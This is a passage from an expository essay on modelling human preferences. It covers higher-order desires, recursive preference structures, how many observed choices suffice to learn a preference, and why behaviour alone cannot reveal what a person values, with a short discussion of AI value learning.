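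They propose to derive it from her ordinary ranking instead. Their rule compares any other ranking with her own, pair by pair, and adds a penalty for each disagreement. In one of their examples, a manager ranks three job candidates a, b, c, and a colleague would have liked b, c, a. The two rankings disagree about two pairs, a against b and a against c. If the manager had ranked them b, a, c, the only disagreement would have been about a against c, so with equal penalties the colleague would have minded less.

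With equal penalties, the 22 bits of Nadia's own ranking are enough to generate the whole nine megabytes. But the rule always puts her current ranking first, so it cannot describe an unwilling smoker. It is better suited to its intended use, judging how far the rankings of a manager or a government are from one's own. To include the smoker, we could store a second ranking, the one she would like to have, and measure disagreements from that, which would still take only 44 bits in total.

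### Where the levels end

Nadia can also ask whether she wants to be someone who wishes she didn't want to smoke. Perhaps she suspects the wish is only snobbery. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to this series of desires about desires, and thought that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from extending it forever.

He also thought that the series could end without being cut off arbitrarily. When someone commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can fairly say that the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise.

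The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this is arbitrary. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes his complaint that a "decisive commitment" just means refusing to go any higher. If a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order one before it counts as the person's own, it's unclear why the second-order desire doesn't need backing too, since it is also just a desire and calling it higher doesn't give it any authority.

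Frankfurt first replied, in 1988, by comparing the case to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column twice and got the same total could add it again, but nothing suggests the answer would change, so stopping isn't arbitrary. In a second reply, in 1992, he appealed to satisfaction, which he defined as "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" one's condition. Satisfaction is a state of the whole mind, not a further desire, so it adds nothing for a higher desire to endorse.

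Peeters accepts that both replies stop the regress but thinks both fail as accounts of what makes someone a person. The first requires an unhealthy degree of self-control and treats unwanted desires as somebody else's. The second requires too little and fits badly with Frankfurt's own picture of a person as someone who actively makes up her mind. For example, a woman who has given up on quitting might feel no urge to change anything.

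These criticisms matter less for modelling. If all the levels above some point agree, a modeller can describe them by writing "and so on upwards", whether the agreement comes from wholehearted commitment or from resignation. The sum-checking argument then gives a reasonable stopping point, where another level would not change any answer.

### How fast the layers grow

If preferences at different levels need not agree, the number of possible rankings grows very fast from one level to the next. With only two outcomes, smoking and abstaining, there are two strict rankings, one for someone with the craving and one for someone without it. Each ranking can go with either outcome, which makes four combinations, such as having the craving and abstaining. A second-order preference ranks these four combinations in one of 4! = 24 ways.

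For the third order, we can pair each of the 24 second-order rankings with each of the two outcomes, which gives 48 combinations and 48! possible rankings, or about 10⁶¹. Pivato (2024), in *Universal recursive preference structures*, argues that the third order should instead rank triples of an outcome, a first-order ranking and a second-order ranking. There are 2 × 2 × 24 = 96 such triples, and about 10¹⁵⁰ ways to rank them.

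These figures count the rankings someone might have, but recording any one of them takes little space. Identifying one of the 24 takes five bits, and identifying one of the 48! takes 203, which would fit in a text message. But a fourth-order ranking of the same kind would have to order about 2.5 × 10⁶¹ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the Sun. Nobody could write out the full hierarchy beyond the third level, even for a smoker with two options.

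A rule can still cover every level of preference, as with the utility functions in the last section. For example, "At every level, prefer whatever favours abstaining" fully describes the preferences about smoking of someone who wants not to smoke, wants to have that preference, and so on.

### Types that rank types

Pivato found a way to do without separate levels of preference. He starts from the observation that people rank their tastes together with what they get. In his example, Scott prefers scotch to bourbon and Bob prefers bourbon to scotch. It makes sense to ask whether it is better to be Scott with bourbon or Bob with scotch. One possible ranking, from best to worst, is Scott with scotch, Bob with bourbon, Bob with scotch, and Scott with bourbon.

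A recursive preference structure, as he calls it, has three ingredients:

- a set of outcomes, such as smoking and abstaining
- a set of types, which are the kinds of person one might be
- for each type, a ranking of all the pairs made up of a type and an outcome

Since each type comes with its own ranking, a preference between types is also a preference between preferences. Here is a small structure for Nadia, with one type that has the craving and another that is free of it:

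| Place | Ranking of the craving type | Ranking of the free type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | free, abstains | free, abstains |
| 2 | craving, smokes | free, smokes |
| 3 | craving, abstains | craving, abstains |
| 4 | free, smokes | craving, smokes |

We find a type's ordinary preference by holding the type fixed. The craving type ranks "craving, smokes" above "craving, abstains", so Nadia will smoke as long as she has the craving. But she ranks being free and abstaining above both. The free type also ranks that option highest of the three, so if Nadia lost the craving, she would be glad. We can keep asking how each type ranks the types she would like to be, for as many steps as we want, and the table will always contain the answers.

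Pivato calls a pair recursively optimal if the type in it ranks no other pair higher. "Free, abstains" passes this test, but "craving, smokes" fails. If the craving type had ranked "craving, smokes" highest, she would be Frankfurt's willing addict, and both pairs would pass. Each Nadia would be living the best life by her own standards but not by the other's. The structure represents both points of view but doesn't determine which is right.

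Pivato says plainly that his theory is about how an ideally rational agent could choose her preferences, not how people do choose them. Still, the table shows that a finite model can represent the answers to an endless series of questions about preferences, because the answers can loop.

### Why no set of types covers every preference

The table is small because it includes only two of the 24 possible rankings. Pivato would like a structure with a type for every possible ranking of the pairs, so that an agent could, in principle, have any preferences.

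A finite set of types cannot include one for every possible ranking. If we add 22 types to the table so that each of the 24 rankings belongs to a type, there are 24 types and 48 pairs, which gives 48! rankings to cover. Each new type creates many more rankings than the one it accounts for.

Pivato notes that there are always more possible preferences than types, even if there are infinitely many types. The proof is much like Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

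1. Assume that every possible ranking of the pairs belongs to some type.
2. For each type t, check whether t strictly prefers being t with coffee to being t with tea.
3. Build a contrary ranking with an upper and a lower tier. If t does have that preference, put "t with tea" in the upper tier and "t with coffee" in the lower one. If not, do the opposite. Everything in the upper tier beats everything in the lower tier, and pairs in the same tier are tied.
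4. This ranking is complete and transitive, so by assumption it belongs to some type, d. If d strictly prefers being d with coffee, then step 3 put "d with tea" higher, so she doesn't. If she doesn't, step 3 put "d with coffee" higher, so she does. Either way there is a contradiction.

The argument rules out a catalogue of all possible people with all possible opinions about each other. It does not show that any one person is too complicated to describe, and Nadia's table is still a good model of her.

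### A structure that holds every level

Pivato gets around the argument by excluding some preferences. He assumes that types and outcomes can be closer together or further apart, and he allows only continuous preferences, so a strict preference for one pair over another must still hold after small enough changes to both pairs.

The contrary ranking breaks this rule. Some types are on the border between preferring coffee and not preferring it, and the contrary ranking treats them in the opposite way from types that are almost exactly like them.

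The restriction also makes the numbers match, much as continuity does for ordinary functions. There are more functions on the real numbers than there are real numbers, but a continuous function is determined by its values at the fractions, so there are only as many continuous functions as real numbers.

Pivato proves that a universal structure then exists, provided that the outcomes form a compact Hausdorff space, as any finite menu does. It has exactly one type for each continuous preference over its own type-outcome pairs, including preferences that leave some pairs unranked. Every other recursive structure over the same outcomes, such as Nadia's table, maps into it in exactly one way. If two types in the original structure have the same preferences and differ only in name, the mapping merges them.

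One can think of a type in this structure as an endless series of increasingly detailed descriptions of a person's preferences. The first gives the part of her ranking of outcomes that stays the same whatever type she might be. The second gives her ranking of outcomes combined with possible first descriptions, the third of outcomes combined with possible second descriptions, and so on. Each description must be consistent with the one before it.

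Pivato shows that the types form a Cantor space whenever the number of outcomes is finite and at least two. Each type then corresponds to an endless string of 0s and 1s, and two types are close if their strings agree for a long way from the start.

So a finite number of digits can record any finite number of levels of a person's preferences, but never all of them. Continuity here means that if Nadia strictly prefers one pair to another, a finite number of digits from the infinite string for each type involved is enough to establish that preference.

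A finite model can cover all of Nadia's levels only if her string follows a rule. A short program can print 010101… forever. A short program could also print the strings for the two types in her table, because the table determines each description from the one before. But most strings follow no rule, so most types have no finite model, like most patterns of taste in an endless series of songs. Pivato's theorem guarantees that every possible person of this kind has a place in the structure, but it doesn't establish which places real people occupy.

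### Levels that matter less and less

*Universal Preference Spaces for Expected Utility via a Banach-type Functorial Fixed Point* (Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis, 2025) models someone who is unsure of her own utility function, unsure how to resolve that uncertainty, and so on. Each level consists of utility functions over lotteries whose prizes come from the level below. The paper builds a universal structure in which a modeller can leave out the higher levels with only a small error, provided they have little effect.

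They cap all distances at 1 and choose a number λ between 0 and 1. If two prizes are a distance d apart, their utilities at the next level may differ by at most λ·d, so differences shrink by at least the factor λ with every level. Banach's fixed-point theorem rests on this idea. If you keep applying a rule that shrinks all distances by such a factor, you approach a single point wherever you start. Here the rule adds a level, and repeating it approaches a space that already contains all the levels. A second version uses sets of utility functions instead of single ones, which allows for incomplete preferences.

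Stopping after n levels then leaves an error of at most λⁿ. With λ = 0.5, the error after ten levels is at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. With λ = 0.9, it takes 66 levels to bring this bound below 0.001, and with λ = 0.99 it takes 688.

The paper assumes λ rather than measuring it in anyone, and the mathematics needs λ to be below 1. That assumption looks wrong for some people. If a man converts to a strict religion because of the kind of person he wants to be, for example, a high-level preference changes what he eats, whom he marries and how he spends his weekends.

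Hayashi ends the series in another way, by assigning each level to a period of time. In the last period of her life, Nadia has no later self, so she has preferences only about what to consume. In the period before, she ranks triples of what she consumes now, what happens next, and which preferences to give her next self. Each earlier period adds another layer, so a life of sixty yearly periods has sixty layers. This covers preferences about future tastes, like the wish to enjoy complex music, but not Nadia's regret about the craving she has now.

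### How many levels people have

In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich suggests that three levels of preference is a realistic limit for most people, at least outside social matters. This is an estimate, not a measurement. His example is John, a smoker who prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. At the third level, John compares these two preferences. If he sides with the wish to change, he is more likely to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he sides with smoking, he probably won't try very hard to quit, and his wish to change may fade in time.

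Stanovich also thinks that a conflict between levels can make someone's first-order preferences less stable, so that they depend more on context and violate the axioms of utility theory more often. If so, a forecaster who only wants to predict cigarette purchases would still benefit from knowing about the conflict. He criticises philosophers for treating the highest level as the true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Similarly, a person can rely on some preferences while revising others, and any of them may turn out to be mistaken, including the highest-order judgement.

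Some people doubt that most of us have articulated preferences beyond the second level. Others find by introspection that they can keep asking "why?" for dozens of steps. But a long chain of reasons isn't the same as a high-order preference. For example, "I want to quit because smoking harms my lungs, and I want healthy lungs because I want to see my grandchildren" has several steps, but every preference in it is first-order.

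The disagreement has practical consequences for researchers who want AI systems to learn what people value. One view is that such a system should learn every level of preference. A person can find fault with anything we use as a stand-in for her values, whether her choices, her statements or what she would think after long reflection, and she can then find fault with how she judged it. A system that treats some level as final cannot correct mistakes made there. People who hold this view accept that the series of levels ends if we are only describing a person's values, because those are somewhere in her brain. They are concerned with what she ought to value, and she can always change her mind about that.

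A critic of this approach objected that any such system must rest on some fixed assumptions that it can't revise. The answer was that these assumptions can be very weak, just as a computer's fixed hardware hardly limits which programs it can run.

Researchers have also suggested two ways of fitting an infinite tower of preferences about preferences into a finite system. The first treats each level as producing the level below it. Since the same mind produces every level, the aim is to find preferences that stay the same when the person judges them by her own standards, similar to Pivato's recursively optimal pairs. The second starts with ordinary preferences and treats the higher levels as corrections to them. This works if the corrections quickly become small, as Arvanitis and colleagues assume.

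If people have only two levels of preferences, both methods may be unnecessary, since a model could copy those two levels directly. A third-level question can still have an answer, though. Nadia may never have considered whether she approves of her wish to quit, but if a friend asks, she will probably come up with an answer. To predict it, a model has to represent how she forms new preferences as well as the ones she already has.

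### Looking for second-order preferences in choices

How much Nadia pays to change her tastes is some evidence of her second-order preferences. In Hayashi's model, a person gives up consumption now to have different preferences later, for example by paying for a course in music appreciation or taking steps to become more patient. The amount she is willing to give up measures how much she values the change. But Hayashi points out that an observer can't separate how well off the later self would be on that self's own scale from how the present self converts that scale into hers. Nadia might pay a lot because she expects the change to make her very happy, or because she gives great weight to a modest improvement.

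Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, offers a formula. He looks at acts of choosing, each of which consists of an option x and the menu A from which the person takes it. Choosing coffee when beer is available is a different act from choosing coffee when there is nothing else. Under his axioms, the value of the act is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v measures how good each option is according to the preferences she thinks she should have, and r(A) is some option on the menu that serves as a point of comparison. The central axiom says that, for any two menus, there is a choice from each such that the two acts are equally good. In other words, one can choose badly from a good menu and well from a bad one.

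Suppose an alcoholic thinks he should prefer coffee to beer, so v is 1 for coffee and 0 for beer. When only one drink is available, its value is 0 whether he compares it with the best option or the worst. If he compares his choice with the best option, coffee is worth 0 and beer −1. He can then feel guilt but not pride, and would be at least as happy with no choice. If he compares it with the worst option, coffee is worth 1 and beer 0, so he can feel pride and would like to have the choice.

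This isn't quite what Frankfurt meant by a second-order desire. Ji separates three complaints a wife might have about unwashed dishes. She may be upset that they are dirty, that her husband chose not to wash them, or that he would dislike washing them even if he did it. Ji's theory is about the second complaint, whereas Nadia's wish to be rid of a craving is more like the third.

Second-order preferences are hard to observe because people usually care about the outcome as well. Ji proposes three tests that use the dictator game, in which one player divides money between himself and a passive recipient.

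One test lets the dictator change which options he has. Suppose he can split $10 evenly or keep $6 and give $4. He expects to be selfish and would be proud to be fair. A third option would give him $6.10 and the recipient $5.10. Both players would get more than under either of the other options, so taking it is neither generous nor selfish and gives him nothing to be proud of. If the gain in money is small enough, he may be happier without the third option. Someone who cared only about the money would never remove it, and Ji argues that earlier theories of temptation and guilt can't explain removing it either.

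Another test combines choices with people's reports of their own well-being, to estimate whether removing the option really does make a dictator better off.

In the remaining test, the recipient appoints the dictator before the game. He picks from several candidates after seeing which options each of them chose and turned down in earlier games. He cares only about his own money, but to get it he has to rank the candidates by their preferences. Ji notes that people do much the same when they hire, vote or date. Because the recipient doesn't make the final choice, the method doesn't have to separate his feelings about choosing from his interest in the outcome. It can check whether people's rankings of other people's preferences satisfy the axioms. But it gives no direct evidence about what people want their own preferences to be, so it couldn't distinguish Nadia from a smoker who is happy to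 smoke.

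## What a finite record of choices can reveal

Anyone who studies Nadia sees only finitely many of her choices. Suppose she has answered some questions like "curry or pizza?", and a forecaster has found a model that fits every answer. Whether the model will predict her next answer depends on how many other models would also have fit.

### Theories that fit anything

A theory could allow Nadia any fixed answer for each of the 45 pairs of canteen dishes, whatever her answers about the others. It would fit any record of her choices perfectly but predict none of them. Even after 44 questions, it would be equally compatible with either answer to the last one.

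Rankings are less flexible. Suppose we ask someone to choose between curry and pizza, and then between pizza and soup. Each of the four possible patterns of answers fits some ranking of the three dishes. If we also ask about curry and soup, there are eight possible patterns, and two of them fit no ranking because they are circular, such as choosing curry over pizza, pizza over soup, and soup over curry. Rankings of three dishes can therefore fit every pattern of answers to at most two questions.

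This number is called the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of two-way questions for which the theory can fit every possible pattern of answers. For the theory with 45 independent answers, it is 45.

*Semantic Sort* (2013) shows that, with n options, at most n − 1 pairwise questions can be chosen so that every possible combination of answers fits some ranking. Suppose ten options are drawn as dots, and each question is a line joining the two options it compares. Nine lines can join the dots without forming a loop, and then any answers fit some ranking. A tenth line must close a loop, and answers can then run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking fits. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) uses the same argument.

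Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, use a story about a theorist and a journal editor to explain why a theory's VC dimension matters. The theorist can't tamper with the answers, but she designs the questionnaire. If it has no more questions than the VC dimension of her theory, she may have chosen questions that the theory would fit whatever the answers were, so the editor shouldn't be impressed that it fits. If it has more, at least one pattern of answers would have refuted the theory.

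The editor's problem is worst when there are infinitely many options, such as amounts of money. If each question compares two options that appear in no other question, any answers fit some complete and transitive ranking. There is no limit to the number of such questions, so the class of these rankings has infinite VC dimension, and even a million answers would be no evidence that Nadia's preferences are transitive.

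More specific theories do better. Suppose Nadia values a dollar tomorrow at a fixed fraction δ of a dollar today. If she chooses $6 today over $10 tomorrow, δ is below 0.6. She can't then choose $10 tomorrow over $8 today, because that would require δ above 0.8. For any two questions of this kind, at least one pattern of answers is impossible, so the VC dimension is 1. In *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018), Chase and Prasad consider payments spread over many days and show that for the standard theories of discounting, the dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of days. If each day could have its own weight, the dimension would grow in proportion to the number of days.

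The number of parameters in a theory is not a reliable guide to its VC dimension, because some theories with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension. A textbook example is the wave u(x) = sin(ωx), with an adjustable frequency ω. If we compare suitably chosen options with one whose utility is 0, we can fit any pattern of answers by adjusting ω, because its decimal digits can encode any number of answers.

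### How many questions are enough

Suppose a theory leaves N candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and Nadia always answers as that model predicts. She answers questions drawn at random from a fixed pool, and the forecaster picks any candidate that agrees with all her answers. IISc's *Lecture-06*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, gives a number of questions that is enough:

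m = (ln N + ln(1/d))/e.

Here e is the share of the pool that the forecaster is willing to predict wrongly, and d is the chance he will accept that his model's error exceeds e.

To derive the formula, we call a candidate bad if it gives the wrong answer to more than a share e of the pool. A bad candidate's chance of agreeing with Nadia on one random question is below 1 − e, so its chance of agreeing on all m is below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−e·m). There are at most N bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with her on all m questions is less than N·exp(−e·m). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

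Let e and d both be 0.05. For the theory about today and tomorrow, if δ can take 1,000 values from 0.001 to 1, ln N is 6.9 and ln(1/d) is 3.0. Their sum divided by 0.05 is about 200, so after 200 random questions the forecaster can be 95 percent confident that his model will predict the answers to at least 95 percent of the pool. For an arbitrary ranking of 1,000 options, N is 1,000 × 999 × … × 1, a number with 2,568 digits, but its logarithm is only about 5,900.

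| What the forecaster wants to learn | Random questions that suffice | Well-chosen questions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| δ, with 1,000 possible values | about 200 | 10 |
| A ranking of 10 dishes | about 360 | 25 |
| A ranking of 1,000 options | about 118,000 | about 9,000 |

The numbers for random questions are sufficient but not minimal, as is obvious for the ten dishes, which form only 45 pairs. The numbers in the last column are smaller because an interviewer can choose each question based on the earlier answers. She can find δ by halving the range of possible values ten times, and a ranking by sorting. She then knows the model exactly rather than to within 5 percent. Chase and Prasad likewise find that even naive ways of choosing questions about payments over time do far better than learning from random ones.

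A ranking is also easier to learn if it has structure. Suppose we can place the options in a space with a few dimensions, such as spiciness and price, and Nadia ranks them by how close they are to her ideal point. The number of well-chosen comparisons needed to learn her ranking can then grow more slowly than the number of options, according to a result by Jamieson and Nowak described in *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020).

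Lecture notes from the University of Washington point out that counting candidates is useless when there are infinitely many. The VC dimension can replace the count. If that dimension is D, the worst case requires some constant times (D + ln(1/d))/e random questions. For a ranking of 1,000 options, D is 999, so that is about 20,000 times the constant.

All these guarantees apply only to questions from the same pool. Two hundred answers about small sums today and tomorrow guarantee nothing about how Nadia will save for retirement. The guarantees also assume that she never contradicts herself, but real people do.

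Purchases are also data about preferences, since each shows what someone chose at given prices and on a given budget. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, stress that it is easier to explain past purchases than to predict future ones. They cite Beigman and Vohra's result that no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions if we assume only that people prefer more of each good. A finite number can be enough if each unit of a good always adds the same amount of utility. Suppose pizza costs twice as much as soup, and Nadia buys all the pizza on offer before any soup. Then a pizza must be worth at least twice as much to her as a soup. Purchases at different prices narrow down these ratios, and the number that suffices grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of goods.

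### The price of flexibility

Economists often make a theory more flexible because people violate a simpler one. In the Ellsberg paradox, for example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

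The max-min theory fits both choices. It assumes that a person considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them. The chance of red is certainly one third, but the chance of black could be zero, so the person bets on red. The chance of "black or yellow" is certainly two thirds, but the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as one third, so the person bets on "black or yellow".

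Basu and Echenique calculate how much flexibility such theories add. For ordinary expected utility, the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world, such as the colours of the ball. With ten states, any questionnaire with eleven questions has some pattern of answers that would refute the theory. Choquet expected utility, which lets the weights people give to events add up to more than 1 or less than 1, has a VC dimension of at least 252 with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. The max-min theory has an infinite VC dimension with three or more states, and the urn has three.

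A general theorem from 1989 then implies that the max-min theory isn't learnable, meaning that no fixed number of answers guarantees good predictions for every max-min preference and every pool of questions. A modeller can avoid this by restricting the sets of probabilities, for example to shapes with at most five corners. The calculations assume that people value money in proportion to its amount. The dimensions would be higher if the modeller also had to learn how much each extra dollar is worth to people.

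### Learning from mistakes

If Nadia sometimes picks the dish she likes less, there may be no ranking that fits all her answers. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study the method of choosing the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. They prove that, with enough random questions, this estimate will almost certainly be as close as we like to her true preference. The forecaster doesn't need to know how often she makes mistakes or on which questions, as long as she is always more likely to choose the option she prefers than the other.

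The theorem restricts which preferences can be candidates. One restriction rules out broad indifference, because someone indifferent between all options could have given any answers. Under this restriction, if a person finds x at least as good as y, there must be options as close as we like to x and y such that she strictly prefers the one near x.

The set of candidates must also be closed, which means that a series of candidates can't approach a preference outside the set. Suppose Nadia always prefers more soup, up to a litre, and the experimenter asks about every amount except zero. One candidate treats no soup as equal to a full litre and ranks a thousandth of a litre as the worst amount. It fits her answers as long as no question has involved less than a thousandth of a litre. A question about a smaller amount can refute it, but a similar candidate with an even smaller worst amount will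 then fit. So the experimenter never learns how she ranks having no soup. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people prefer more to less.

Under these conditions the estimate converges even if the VC dimension is infinite. If the dimension is finite, Chambers and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of questions needed to reach a given accuracy, whatever her preference is. This bound can be enormous. One example is expected utility over three prizes, where her chance of choosing the better lottery rises in proportion to the difference in utility. Halving the permitted error in her utilities multiplies the bound by about a million, though far fewer questions would probably be enough.

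Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering Utility* that recovering a utility function takes slightly more than recovering a preference. For example, an analyst could halve the scale of Nadia's utilities after every question. Each utility function might represent her preferences correctly, but the numbers would all shrink towards zero, and a function that is zero everywhere represents total indifference. *Recovering Utility* shows that the problem can be solved for many standard theories when the options are sums of money and people prefer more money to less.

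### One record, three minds

The recovery theorem assumes that Nadia tends to choose what she prefers. Without an assumption like this, even a complete record of her behaviour would not reveal her preferences.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by two components, a reward function and a planner. Her reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants to take it. Her planner turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour they produce together.

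Suppose Nadia always eats curry on weekdays and pizza at weekends. At least three descriptions fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for curry on weekdays and pizza at weekends, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for curry on weekdays and pizza at weekends, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the rota out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

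A person who makes a given set of choices could be getting exactly what she wants, getting exactly what she doesn't want, or acting from habit without wanting anything. The habit explanation is compatible with every possible reward function, because choices made from habit don't depend on the reward function.

More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. The logit rule has the same problem, because reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every prediction unchanged. Modellers avoid this by assuming that β is positive.

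Armstrong gives a simpler example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. A machine presses button 0 over and over. If an outsider presses a button called X, the machine switches to button 1, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. We know everything about how the machine works, but we can still describe its goal in at least three ways:

- It wants to press button 0, and X interferes with it, like forced brain surgery.
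- It wants to press button 1, and X frees it to do so, like a release from tedious social obligations.
- It wants to press whichever button it is pressing, and X changes what it enjoys.

One reader objected that a retractable pen also changes its behaviour when someone presses a button, and nobody asks what the pen wants. On this view the machine has no goals, so there is no right answer about what it wants. A chess program is different, because it predicts the results of its moves and picks the one that scores highest. Armstrong replied that many unexamined human values are like the machine, because seemingly irrelevant events can push them one way or the other. The reader's objection to the example is a good one, but it doesn't affect the general argument, which applies to people who do have goals.

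### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferences can't be inferred from choices by picking the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits Nadia determines her behaviour. So a program for the pair becomes a program for her behaviour with only a short addition.
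2. From a program for her behaviour, another short addition produces any of the three pairs in the table. For instance, "give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else" defines the first reward function.
3. So all three pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing the signs in any pair also takes only a short addition. If the sensible account of Nadia is that she likes curry and usually manages to get it, an almost equally simple account is that she hates curry and usually fails to avoid it. This reasoning holds only for programming languages in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

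Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule for telling mistakes from preferences. This part of the argument is weaker because, as one critic pointed out, a sensible account can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate very complex behaviour.

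The same critic objected that, if the argument were sound, physicists couldn't discover the laws of nature either. Physicists could describe the universe as an empty starting point plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. They reject such descriptions, and simplicity may be enough to justify doing so if the real laws give the shortest description of the data.

This defence seems to work less well for human behaviour. A brain may not have separate parts for holding goals and pursuing them, so the shortest program for Nadia's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts of the program to count as her goals. The critic accepted this, and thought the decision would take a philosophical debate about what rationality is. Even if simplicity ruled out the strange accounts in the table, it would still barely distinguish the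 sensible account from its mirror image.

### What else an observer can use

People work out what others want all the time, and those others often agree that the guess was right. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't establish them.

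The assumptions needed to infer preferences from choices can be quite weak. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a small child repeatedly choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume only that people learn to get more of what they want, we can infer that the child prefers the cupcake, without assuming that the early choices were rational. We can then also use crying and smiling as signs of what the child prefers in other situations.

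Such assumptions work best for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, because those are the cases people developed and tested them on. They are less reliable for someone with an unusual mind or from a very different culture. But when judging whether Nadia likes curry, it seems reasonable to assume that people tend to choose what they like.

An observer can also examine the thinking that leads to a person's choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one very unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting as if he has that pair, but Alice stays in. She might want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob, think he has the better hand because he seems confident, and want to flatter him by losing. Her decision is the same in both cases but her reasoning is different, so an observer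 who could follow that reasoning would know which motive she had.

Variable names might make this easy in a computer program. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. In practice, we would watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. That would settle the matter for most people, but only because they assume that her goals stay the same and that she is trying to achieve them.

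Another reply compares values to the files on a computer. A physicist could predict everything the computer does from its particles, without mentioning files, and many ways of matching files to particles would be compatible with those predictions. Computers obviously have files, yet an argument like Armstrong's would seem to show that they don't. For most purposes, "what you see when you open the file viewer" is a good enough definition of a computer's files. Similarly, we might define people's values as whatever their actions serve better than most other possible actions would. The analogy is a good reason not to conclude that people have no values. It helps less when we need to know exactly what those values are, because people agree about what the file viewer shows but not about which of their actions are mistakes.

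### Where the ambiguity matters

A canteen manager deciding how much curry to cook does not need to know which of the three accounts of Nadia is correct, because they all imply the same lunches.

The difference matters if he wants to help her. If she is getting what she wants, he should keep serving curry on weekdays. If she is getting what she doesn't want, he should stop serving it, and if she has no wants, it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does without knowing someone's reward function, there is some possible reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

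Real cases are less extreme but have the same structure. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A shop could use those digits to forecast sales without knowing why they matter, but a regulator would want to know whether people with high numbers value the goods more or are making a mistake. Similarly, if a manipulative advertisement makes Nadia buy a blender, the sale doesn't show whether she wanted one.

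New situations make even forecasting difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what Nadia would do in every situation, but a real forecaster has to extrapolate from the ones he has seen. Suppose she gets an app that orders whatever she truly wants. Her lunches will stay the same if she has been choosing well and change if she has been choosing badly.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that we can extend what we know about people's values to situations they have never faced. He has never met the cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron, but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things that the cousin presumably values, such as health.

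He proposes that the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and being healthy at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 20 percent to 5 percent. Her expected value is −20 without the vaccine and −5 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's flu, its value falls to 0. A plain utility function that assigns 15 to being vaccinated can't predict this change, because it doesn't include her reason for wanting the vaccine.

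To use this method, someone must first identify Miriam's more basic values and her beliefs, which her behaviour alone doesn't determine. When Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that he hates anchovies, we can infer that he made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a helper should do when someone's values rest on a false belief. For example, a man may smoke only because he thinks cigarettes are harmless. His purchases will show that he wants them, but he would stop buying them if he knew they were harmful.

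## Predictions that a person can learn of and defy

When a forecaster predicts Nadia's lunches without her knowledge, his forecasts don't affect what she eats. But if the canteen manager tells her she will have the curry, she may order soup to prove him wrong. Sometimes a person can work out a prediction without being told. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another crash, and may prove him wrong by driving more carefully.

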